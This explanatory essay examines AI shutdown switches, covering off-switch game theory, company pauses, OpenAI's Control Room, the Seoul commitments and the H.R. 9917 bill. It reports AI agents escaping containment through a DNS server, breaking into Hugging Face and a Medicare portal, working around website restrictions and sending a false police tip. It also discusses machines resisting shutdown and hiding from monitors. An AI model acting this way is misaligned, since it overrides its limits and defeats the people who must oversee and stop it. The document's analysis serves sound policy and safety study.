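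In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) retells Russell's example of a robot, Rob, that may book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. Rob estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice will say yes, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. In a second version, Rob is more confident and expects a value between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is then worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob should still ask, but the advantage is only 0.5.

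Now suppose Alice is equally likely to give a wrong answer however much is at stake. In the first version, Rob does better by asking as long as she is wrong less than about 31% of the time. In the second, where Rob is more confident, the limit is about 1.2%, so if Alice is wrong 2% of the time, he should book the hotel without asking her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a more general result for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ²:

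Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

Here π′ measures how much more likely the owner is to allow an action as it gets better, and Pr(correction) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the owner's good judgment. The second term is the robot's expected loss if she overruled it at random. An owner who presses the button at random has a π′ of zero, so the robot gains nothing by waiting for her and has no reason to accept her shutdowns.

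Their example of a bad decision-maker is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car's task is clear and the toddler is unlikely to recognize a fault, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

A very uncertain robot defers readily, but it is also bad at choosing useful actions to propose, so designers can't solve the problem by making machines as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from, which is discouraging for systems that do complicated work.

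### Objections to the off-switch game

The original game assumes that the robot and its owner have the same goal, that asking her has no downside, and that they play only once. It also assumes that the robot learns about her wishes only from her decision about the switch, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede is a limitation. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, use that source to learn what she wants, and then decide for itself.

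The game depends most on the robot's doubt about its goal. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a later version, also finds that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what the human wants and knows that the human is irrational. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers machines that treat their goal as settled and see no value in correction. To such a machine, human oversight is only a risk that somebody will cancel the goal. Clark argues that this holds even if the goal is human welfare. The machine would have no reason to kill anyone, but it might still try to stop people from ever using their power to overrule it. Clark acknowledges that whether real systems hold their goals this firmly is an open question.

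Programmers can also get the machine's model of human values wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases in which such errors remove the machine's incentive to follow a shutdown command. Carey thinks it is important to look for designs that rely on fewer things going right, so that obedience might depend on one small, verified piece of software. This seems the right standard for an emergency switch, since people will need the switch most when something else in the system has gone wrong.

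*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) argues that a robot can serve an imperfect human better by acting on its best estimate of her preferences than by following every order. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether ignoring a bad shutdown command is desirable or a flaw. Ignoring a bad command may be desirable for ordinary requests, but it is a flaw for an emergency switch, because the holder uses the switch when people no longer trust the machine's estimate.

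Another difficulty is that the machine may know things the human doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) showed that a machine may then avoid shutdown even if the human reasons perfectly. In their example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two the code suits. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the best average score is 1. The wrong code would crash the old system, so a human with that system refuses all code, even code that would have worked. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about new-style code and runs old-style code without asking, because old-style code does little damage on the new system.

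Garber and colleagues also proved that if the human knows everything the machine knows, the machine loses nothing by always deferring. However, they found cases in which giving the human some extra information made the machine defer less.

Neth objects that a machine might not value learning what people want. The off-switch result relies on the same reasoning as the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Good's theorem holds for someone who maximizes average value and is certain they will update their beliefs correctly. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst case might avoid information that could mislead it, and a realistic machine can't be certain of its updating because exact updating is often too hard to compute. Even a machine that wants to learn might mishear the answer, which has the same effect as an owner giving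 the wrong one.

Neth also notes that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to maximizing average value. The off-switch game is therefore a poor guide to how a particular model will behave. It is more useful for showing what would have to be true before anyone could rely on a machine to accept shutdown for good reasons of its own.

### How the holder's judgment affects obedience

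If a machine reasons this way, its willingness to accept a shutdown depends partly on who holds the switch. A holder who understands the system and stops it only when it is doing harm gives the machine a reason to treat a shutdown as evidence of a mistake. A holder who reacts to every false alarm weakens that reason. An official who shuts systems down to punish a company also weakens it, because the order is then not evidence that the system was harming people.

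The need for good judgment about when to shut a system down favors holders with technical skill and access to the system's records, which AI companies are more likely to have than governments. But a company that waits until the danger reaches 4% when society's threshold is 0.5% decides poorly from the public's point of view, however well it understands its model. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer points out that human control requires people to judge well whether to shut a system down and then to act on that judgment. They may fail to act because they want to keep the system's benefits.

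Operators may also hesitate to carry out an order if they doubt the holder's judgment. Lewis and Tertrais mention an American submarine captain who indicated he would insist on confirmation and justification if a launch order arrived in peacetime. A data center manager who doubts that an official understands AI might ask questions before cutting off a hospital's access to its records. Those questions could prevent a wrongful shutdown, but they would delay the shutdown in a real emergency.

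One option is to take people out of the decision. Conitzer discusses giving an AI system the primary goal of shutting itself down, but making this possible only if it develops dangerous abilities, so that a weaker system would do useful work instead. The system might do damage while trying to reach the shutdown button, or shut itself down after people had come to depend on it. Its owners could also restart it with the button harder to reach.

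## AI companies as holders of the switch

An AI company holds the shutdown switch for its own models by default. Its staff are usually the first people who can notice that a model is misbehaving. It also owns or rents the servers that run the model, so it can stop the model without asking anyone.

This head start is greatest with models the company hasn't released, because outsiders may not know they exist. The company can also look inside a model, while a victim of an attack usually sees only what the model does to the victim's own computers. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the July break-in at Hugging Face, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Small detectors now check the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, which is a word or part of a word. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators,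 which examine the model's reasoning and actions.

An AI company may not control every server that runs its model. Second Thoughts' blog post *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* points out that to stop GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, OpenAI would have had to turn off several of its own services. It would also have needed help from Microsoft, which ran GPT-4 for its own customers. Both companies probably had experimental copies too, and may not have had a full list of them.

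### What companies promised at Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu. More had joined by February 2025, according to the British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The press called the agreement a kill switch, for example in Fortune's *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’* (Sloan, 2024).

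In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by AGORA, each company promises to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and to continue developing a model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below them. If they can't reduce the risk enough, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", though the text doesn't mention a switch.

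Under this agreement, each company promises to stop itself. The company sets the threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it. Its home government may have a say in the threshold "as appropriate", but gets no power to order a halt. The text has no deadline for stopping a model already running and no rule about who may restart it. Sloan noted at the time that the agreement had no legal force and did not bind competitors that hadn't signed.

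There was already some reason to doubt voluntary promises. At a 2023 summit, four major developers had agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Three of them had not provided that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Still, promises to halt became a normal part of company safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists conditions for halting development as one of those elements. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI won't release a model that reaches "High" capability without sufficient safeguards. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI requires safeguards even during development.

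At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject its advice. A board committee oversees these decisions. Peters reported in 2024, in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*, that the committee could delay a model's launch. But that power would not have helped in July 2026, because OpenAI never meant to launch the model that did most of the damage.

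### How OpenAI halts a research job

OpenAI now has something close to a real switch for its research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs in which its research models run and can stop their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works:

1. A monitoring system that finds a serious problem sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
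2. The next time the job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. The software finds that the job has lost its permission and refuses the request.

The 35-second delay comes from temporarily stored permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove it. The check happens in the shared software that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each researcher remembering to build a stop function into a program. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses every request, so an agent that disabled Control Room would cut itself off. But an outage could also stop all of OpenAI's frontier research at once.

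Control Room covers frontier research, and 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has separate emergency measures for its public services. The 35-second figure therefore does not measure how fast OpenAI could withdraw ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out the safeguards for each stage. Before releasing a new model, OpenAI lets employees use it in their ordinary work. The model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI monitors all this use of its frontier models but relies less on isolating them at this stage, so a model could do more damage to the company's own systems if it were halted late.

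A fast switch also doesn't help until a person or an automatic system uses it. On September 20, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline found during a search task that it could still reach a domain-name server, and it used the server to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

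At that pace, cutting the 35 seconds to zero would make almost no difference, but a working link between the alarm and the switch would have saved more than two hours. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alarms applied to the September alert, staff were about two hours late.

### What companies have stopped so far

OpenAI and Anthropic made at least four significant decisions to stop or hold back their own work between July and October 2026.

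| What the company stopped | Evidence | How long | Known or likely cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face break-in and signs that a coming model, Astra, might be a critical hacking risk | Two weeks from late July, longer for some work | Research delays and extra computing for monitoring |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | The September 20 escape | September 20 to October 1 | Eleven days of work and one abandoned training run |
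| OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety tests and researchers' concerns | OpenAI released a successor in November | A missed launch in October |
| Anthropic: live internet access in internal evaluations | Claude's unauthorized actions on real websites | In force from October | Probably less realistic tests |

In each case the company was both holder and operator. OpenAI's August account attributes its decisions only to "we", so outsiders can't tell whether the safety staff, the chief executive or the board made the final decisions.

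The first halt was more extensive than "two weeks" suggests. Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed these jobs one by one. The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. On August 18, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, and Mia Glaese, who leads its alignment work, said "We are very far from everything running back to normal", as Forkast reported. OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays" but gives no total. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

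Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, concludes from the September escape that the August improvements were insufficient. This seems right, although the new monitoring caught the escape within minutes. OpenAI promised to stay paused until it had confirmed the gap was closed and run more simulated attacks. It also abandoned training the model involved and planned to start a new run, according to TechSpot. In a statement quoted in KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

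Both times, OpenAI had the authority to restart and set its own conditions for doing so. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the second pause, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would make careless restarts harder, and it would help more if someone outside the company had to accept the documentation.

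OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a company will give up sales for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. The sacrifice was limited, though, because by November 17 the testing company Artificial Analysis already ranked the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, second among all models.

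In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This was narrower than OpenAI's pauses because Anthropic could still train and test its models offline.

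None of these four decisions took a product away from paying customers. Companies have shown that they will interrupt research or postpone a launch, but not that they would voluntarily withdraw a profitable model that businesses depend on. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June, it was responding to a government order.

In an older and only slightly more encouraging case from 2016, Microsoft withdrew Tay, an experimental chatbot, 16 hours after its release because users had manipulated it into producing offensive messages. The company had little to lose by withdrawing it because Tay was an experiment. About a week later, Microsoft failed to control the restart when it accidentally put Tay back online during testing.

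### How long outsiders waited to hear

A company that holds the switch also controls much of what outsiders learn about its mistakes. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian authorities didn't hear about it until September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patient records. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

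Anthropic was also slow to detect and report a false tip that its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Fortune covered the case in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Late discovery and late reporting are different failures. A company can't use its switch to respond to an incident it hasn't noticed, even if it is willing to. If it notices the incident but says nothing, the victims can't protect themselves and a government can't judge whether the company should have stopped the model. It isn't clear how much late discovery and late reporting each contributed to these two delays.

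OpenAI has since become faster at disclosing incidents. It disclosed the September 20 escape on September 25. 日本時事新聞 reports that any OpenAI employee can now propose an incident for publication, and that the company also searches for incidents itself. If staff disagree about whether to publish, the Safety Advisory Group decides, which keeps the final decision inside the company.

Outsiders can sometimes find incidents on their own. In September, Transluce, an independent AI research firm, reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website. OpenAI did not confirm this, and the department found no evidence that the attempt had affected its site. Transluce could investigate because the agents had acted on the open internet. It would have had much less evidence if they had stayed inside OpenAI's network.

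### Competition and shareholders

OpenAI's first pause came while its closest rival, Anthropic, carried on. Days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic had argued that its safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down, citing a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic may have been right about its own models, but a company that expects its rivals to use a pause to get ahead will wait for stronger evidence of danger than it otherwise would.

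Competitors could try to solve this by slowing down together. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman backed a call by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei to slow development so that safeguards could catch up. TechSpot reports that this helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. The suit may fail, but the risk of similar suits gives companies another reason not to coordinate. If a government ordered every company to pause, they wouldn't need to agree among themselves.

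Public shareholders add to the pressure against shutting a system down. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of that day, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At that value, a shutdown that lowered the share price by 1% would cost shareholders about $17.5 billion. But listed companies have to tell investors about serious business risks, which could bring some incidents to light sooner.

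A company might also stop a model for a bad reason, such as cutting off one customer to win an argument or hurt a competitor. It has little to gain from shutting down its whole service. Government customers also worry about being cut off, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

### When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive

One way to resist commercial pressure is to give the final say to people inside the company who don't profit from it. OpenAI had such an arrangement in 2023, when a nonprofit board controlled the company. The board's strongest power was to dismiss the chief executive.

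OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

Second Thoughts treats the dismissal at OpenAI as a test of whether people could shut down an AI system and keep it off. Senior employees had been about to receive multimillion-dollar payouts from a share sale that valued the company at a reported $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. Stopping a dangerous AI system would create a similar conflict. Shareholders, employees and customers would know exactly what they had lost, but the benefit to everyone else would be uncertain because the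 disaster might never have happened.

A good objection to this comparison is that the board was not trying to stop a dangerous system. Second Thoughts itself quotes the journalist Ezra Klein, who concluded from interviews on both sides that it was "a pure fight over control". WilmerHale, a law firm hired to review the events, found in 2024 that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not prompted the dismissal. A reader of the blog post argued that the board lost because it never gave an adequate reason, and that a shutdown could work if there were a real reason for it.

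The objection makes the case much weaker evidence about safety shutdowns. Staff who threatened to resign over an unexplained dismissal might well accept a two-week pause if they saw proof that a model had attacked another company. But a safety board may not always have such clear proof, or be free to share it. Publishing evidence that includes a new way to break into banks, for example, would be dangerous. The crisis also shows that legal authority isn't enough when the staff who must carry out an order would rather leave.

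Staff can also push for a halt. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its researchers raised. The outcome in 2023 therefore depended partly on what the staff believed, and a switch holder who explains the evidence to them in advance would have a better chance of carrying out a halt.

Second Thoughts recommends giving shutdown authority to an independent group, probably a government body, protected from outside pressure. Its model is the range safety officer, who decides when to destroy a rocket that has gone off course. It also recommends clear criteria for a shutdown and regular rehearsals. Even with these measures, the post calls relying on a shutdown "an extremely questionable safety plan".

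### Anthropic's trustees and the resident evaluators

Anthropic has a different internal check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. Under the design Anthropic published in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees would gain the power to elect a majority of the board within four years.

The Trust's main power is therefore over who runs the company. If the chief executive refused to stop a dangerous model, the trustees could choose new directors, who could appoint a new chief executive to stop it. This might work in a months-long dispute, but it is far too slow for a system that is attacking somebody's network. The 2023 design also lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Investors united against a shutdown might be able to weaken the Trust,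 although getting that many of them to agree would be difficult.

Both companies have also let outside evaluators in. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees would get access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Those evaluators publish independently too, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

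These arrangements let the evaluators look and publish, but not order a halt. An evaluator who saw a model escaping would have to persuade the company to stop it. The threat of a critical report might help, but a report that comes out weeks later can't stop an attack in progress. The evaluators are more likely to help with disclosure, since a company would find it harder to leave an incident like the Medicare breach unreported for three months with outsiders on site.

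Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Bank examiners, however, work for regulators that can order a bank to stop a dangerous practice. METR is a nonprofit, and its staff would have to rely on publicity or ask a government to step in if Anthropic ignored their advice.

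## How a government shutdown order would work in law

A company can stop its own model because it controls the servers, but a government needs legal authority to force a shutdown. In the United States, that authority is patchy. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules for using it, as its export-control order against Anthropic showed in June.

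The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a U.S. House bill, would let the secretary of homeland security order AI systems shut down in an emergency. The AI companies would carry out the order. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026.

### Which companies and systems the bill covers

Under the bill, an AI system is a "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is a "covered entity" if it runs such a system, offers it to others and, with its affiliates, took in at least $500 million in revenue from it in the previous calendar year. TechTarget expects the revenue test to limit the bill to major AI developers and systems builders. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

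Because the cost test uses market prices, a company that owns its chips can't avoid coverage by reporting that it spent very little. But whether a model is covered can then depend on the price of chip time. If a model took 60 million hours of chip time to develop, it would cost $120 million at $2 an hour and would be covered. If the price fell to $1.50, the same model would cost $90 million and would no longer be covered, although it would be no less dangerous.

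The effect of the revenue test depends on what "such technology" means. If it means one particular model, even a best-selling new one would not be covered until the next calendar year, because it earned nothing the year before its release. If it means a company's AI service as a whole, each new version would be covered from its first day. The secretary could settle this in the new rules that the bill requires on both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

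Rep. Ted Lieu acknowledges in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. An order to their developers would achieve little anyway, because anyone can download the models.

### What has to go wrong before an order

The trigger is a "covered incident", of which the bill lists four kinds:

- Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
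- The system does something that its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario". Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights without permission.

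None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws.

Only the second kind of incident has a minimum size. If a coding assistant changes a permission setting without being asked, that is arguably a loss-of-control incident, and the company would have 15 days to report it to the Department of Homeland Security. The department could receive many trivial reports.

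In another way, the trigger is too narrow, because the secretary can issue an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred". In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation praises the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the bill mentions credible risk only in a passage about the graduated controls that companies might have to build, and the emergency power doesn't extend to risks. If a company found that its model could help make a biological weapon, and the model had neither hidden this nor misbehaved, the secretary could not order a shutdown.

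The June order concerned this kind of dangerous ability. Lieu's office says H.R. 9917 addresses the problem that led the Commerce Department to "awkwardly use an export law" against models with advanced hacking skills. But hacking skill isn't a covered incident, so the bill would probably not have authorized a shutdown in June either.

### From the order to the courtroom

Once there has been an incident, the procedure runs as follows:

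1. The secretary, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), determines that a covered incident has occurred. The secretary has to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but doesn't need their agreement.
2. The secretary orders the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. This can mean suspending particular accounts, cutting off all users, stopping inference or shutting the system down.
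3. The company preserves the model weights and the system's records, warns users as far as practicable and confirms that it has carried out the order. CISA verifies this, for example by inspecting the site. The secretary also sends Congress a report.
4. Within 48 hours of the order, the company may petition the secretary to reconsider. The petition doesn't suspend the order. The secretary has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal.
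5. Within 60 days of the order, the company may ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it.

A company that used its full 48 hours might therefore wait a week for the department's answer. The bill does not require the company to petition the secretary first, so it could go straight to court. Federal courts can generally suspend an agency's order while they consider a case. A hospital that depended on the model would have no right of appeal under the bill.

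The bill also has no procedure for restarting a system. An order has no expiry date, and the secretary has no duty to lift it once the company has fixed the fault. A shutdown that was right on the first day could become wrongful by the third month, and the company would still need the secretary or a court to end it.

Fines go up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $20 million is almost 15 times what its system earns in a day. But a system that brings in more than $7.3 billion a year earns over $20 million a day, so its owner might lose more money by obeying the order than by paying the fine. The secretary can also ask the attorney general to sue. A lawsuit is probably the more serious threat to a rich company, because executives who ignore a judge's order risk being held in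 contempt.

One clause could weaken all of this by excusing violations that result from a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a faulty reporting system, but taken literally, it would also excuse a company whose off switch failed during an emergency.

The secretary can give orders only to a covered company, and the operator who can stop the system may not be one. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, adapts it for hacking and runs it as an agent on rented computers. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, while sending the firm false logs. The model's developer has no control over the agent. The firm nominally does, but a firm of that size is unlikely to earn $500 million from it, so H.R. 9917 might leave the secretary unable to order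 anyone who could stop the agent. If private firms don't act voluntarily in such a case, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts, which would take time.

### Would the bill have applied in July?

The break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of H.R. 9917 because the bill's sponsors cite the incident as a reason for the legislation. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to third parties. That would exclude the research model that did most of the damage, which had no outside users and no sales.

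The text can also be read more widely, to cover unreleased models. The outside user and revenue tests apply to the company, so the technology only has to meet the test for what its computing would cost. OpenAI probably qualifies as a covered company through the products it sells. It would then have to be able to shut down "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could include an unreleased model that cost enough to develop. A court might accept either reading, so Congress should specify which one it intends.

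The bill's testing exclusion is a bigger obstacle. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation". Government lawyers could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

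Even if the government won that argument, it would still have to show that the break-in was one of the four kinds of incident. Nobody died, so the second kind would require proof of $100 million in damage. A loss-of-control scenario requires an unintended goal, and OpenAI concluded that its models were only trying to pass the test, as it had told them to, although they used forbidden means. The bill's examples, which include disobeying instructions in a "high-stakes context", might be enough to cover this, but OpenAI would have a respectable case against that reading.

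If the government had won on every point, OpenAI's report would have been due on August 4, because the company had traced the break-in to its models by July 20. That deadline fell six days after OpenAI shut down the last version it found. Officials could not have known about the alert in June or the decision to restart the tests on July 7. H.R. 9917 would have done more good if OpenAI had refused to stop, but OpenAI did not refuse.

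The bill fits these events poorly because it was written before OpenAI disclosed them. The sponsors' copy is dated July 13, eight days before the disclosure.

There is a good reason for some exclusion. Developers provoke their models into misbehaving to find out what they might do. If they had to report every act of concealment to an agency that could shut the model down, they would have a reason to test less. Congress could keep the exclusion for tests that affect only computers whose owners have agreed to take part, and drop it as soon as a model reaches any other computer. The secretary couldn't make this change alone, because the yearly rules can redefine covered entities and covered technologies but not covered incidents.

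### A decision by officials the president can dismiss

The secretary of homeland security, the director of CISA, and the two officials whom the secretary must consult all serve at the president's pleasure. A president who wanted a shutdown, or wanted to prevent one, could replace any of them who disagreed.

The bill has some protection against wrongful shutdowns. An order has to be proportionate, Congress receives a report, and the company can go to court. But if the secretary decides to leave a dangerous system running, a court has no order to review, Congress receives no report, and people whom the system might harm have no right to petition. A president who sees AI as a race with China could leave the switch unused without breaking any rule in the bill.

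Aviation law handles appeals better than H.R. 9917 would. In an emergency, the Federal Aviation Administration can suspend an airline's certificate immediately. The airline then has 48 hours to challenge the claim that there is an emergency, and a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, has five days to respond. H.R. 9917 sets the same deadlines, but an AI company would have to petition the official who had just shut it down. Sending the petition to someone else would be a small change to the bill and wouldn't delay the original order.

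### Other bills, orders and laws

At the end of November, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If Congress doesn't, the bill will expire and he will have to introduce it again. He would then be in a stronger position because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on November 18 and their party will control the House.

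The table compares it with other proposals and with the main European power.

| Measure | What it would do or does | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H.R. 9917, US House (Lieu and Moran) | Lets the homeland security secretary order a slowdown or shutdown after a covered incident | In committee at the end of November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act, US Senate (Kennedy) | Requires companies to build a shutdown button for superintelligent models | Blocked on September 16, 2026 |
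| AI Emergency Button Act, US House (Kean) | Requires developers to install an emergency kill switch | Introduced on September 24, 2026 |
| SB 1047, California | Required developers to be able to shut down models they controlled | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Executive order N-9-26, California | Advances the creation of a kill switch | Issued on September 18, 2026, with recommendations on November 18 |
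| Data center amendment, Britain | Emergency shutdown power over data centers | Refused by the government in September 2026 |
| AI Act, European Union | Lets the European Commission have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Enforcement powers in force since August 2, 2026 |

According to a press release carried by Targeted News Service, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass his kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. The bill is probably S. 5417, which Feldgoise and colleagues list among the kill-switch proposals. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. In Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), Paul says that regulating a whole industry in a single day would be "crazy" and calls for hearing from people in the industry first. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks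 AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) says the Senate blocked the bill, but senators never voted on it, so the episode reveals little about how many of them would support a kill switch.

Still, Kennedy himself told Fox News that his party had "no appetite" for AI legislation. The day before, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, had reported that senators expected none of their AI bills to advance. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, thought the chance of action before the midterm elections was essentially gone.

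Representative Tom Kean Jr. of New Jersey introduced a House bill with the same name eight days later. His press release describes it in nearly the same words as Kennedy's. Lieu's bill, unlike that description, names the official who can order a shutdown. If a law requires a company to install a switch but gives nobody else the right to use it, the switch stays under the company's control.

Another bill, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders, would go much further by permanently banning artificial superintelligence and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would prevent some systems from being built, which an emergency switch can't do, but it would not by itself establish how officials should stop a system that was already out of control.

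California came close to requiring a shutdown switch two years earlier, with SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of large models under their control, and the state attorney general could have sued those who broke the rules. Developers would have held the switch, although TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* presents the bill as an attempt to create one that government could use. SB 1047 would also have put a shutdown duty on companies that rent out large computing clusters. H.R. 9917 puts no such duty on these companies, though one would help in a case like the hacking agent that Colgan and colleagues imagine.

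Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, arguing that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. In September 2026 he issued an order to advance the creation of a kill switch. A governor's order can direct state agencies, but a new duty on private companies, backed by fines, generally needs a law. The November recommendations also generally can't create such a duty on their own.

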